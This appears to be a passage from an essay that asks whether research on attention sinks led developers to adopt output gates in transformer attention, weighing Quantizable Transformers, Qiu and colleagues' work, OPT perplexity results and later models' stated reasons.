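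One argument for crediting the observation is that Qiu and colleagues name *Quantizable Transformers* as the earlier work closest to theirs. They therefore knew, at least by the time they published, that a gate derived from the no-op idea already existed. They describe that work as covering encoder models such as BERT and vision transformers, which understates it. Bondarenko and colleagues also trained gated versions of OPT, a language model that predicts the next token, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the observation had already led to a gate that worked on language models of this kind.

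The history of that gate counts against the defence. It was public for two years before any of the openly documented models that now use gates appeared. It helped with 8-bit storage but barely changed quality at full precision, where perplexity was 15.55 instead of 15.84 in the smallest OPT model and slightly worse in the largest. A developer choosing by full-precision scores would have had little reason to add it. Gates spread after Qiu and colleagues showed that they improved large models, reduced sudden jumps in the loss and allowed higher learning rates. Those results came from trial and comparison, at a scale the Qualcomm team couldn't match.

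The counterfactual is clearest for the gate, which would very probably have arrived in 2025 even if nobody had noticed attention to separators or first tokens. Gates would still have been a standard part of neural networks, and developers would still have been putting them on attention outputs, as in FLASH and RetNet. The Forgetting Transformer, which Qiu and colleagues also cite, had gated the output of softmax attention and reported significant gains. Researchers would also still have had the SwitchHead puzzle to investigate.

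The observation may have had more influence on how developers saw the gate once it existed. Qiu and colleagues put "Attention-Sink-Free" in their paper's title and described their released models the same way, which linked the gate to a problem that many researchers already recognised. That could have sped up its adoption, but the reasons other developers gave for using a gate offer little support for this. Moonshot AI mentions only attention selectivity, and the K2 Team argues that its gate makes attention more expressive. Without the research on sinks, Qiu and colleagues would have lacked an explanation for some of their results, but they would still have had the training curves and benchmark scores that a developer needs to decide whether to use a gate.
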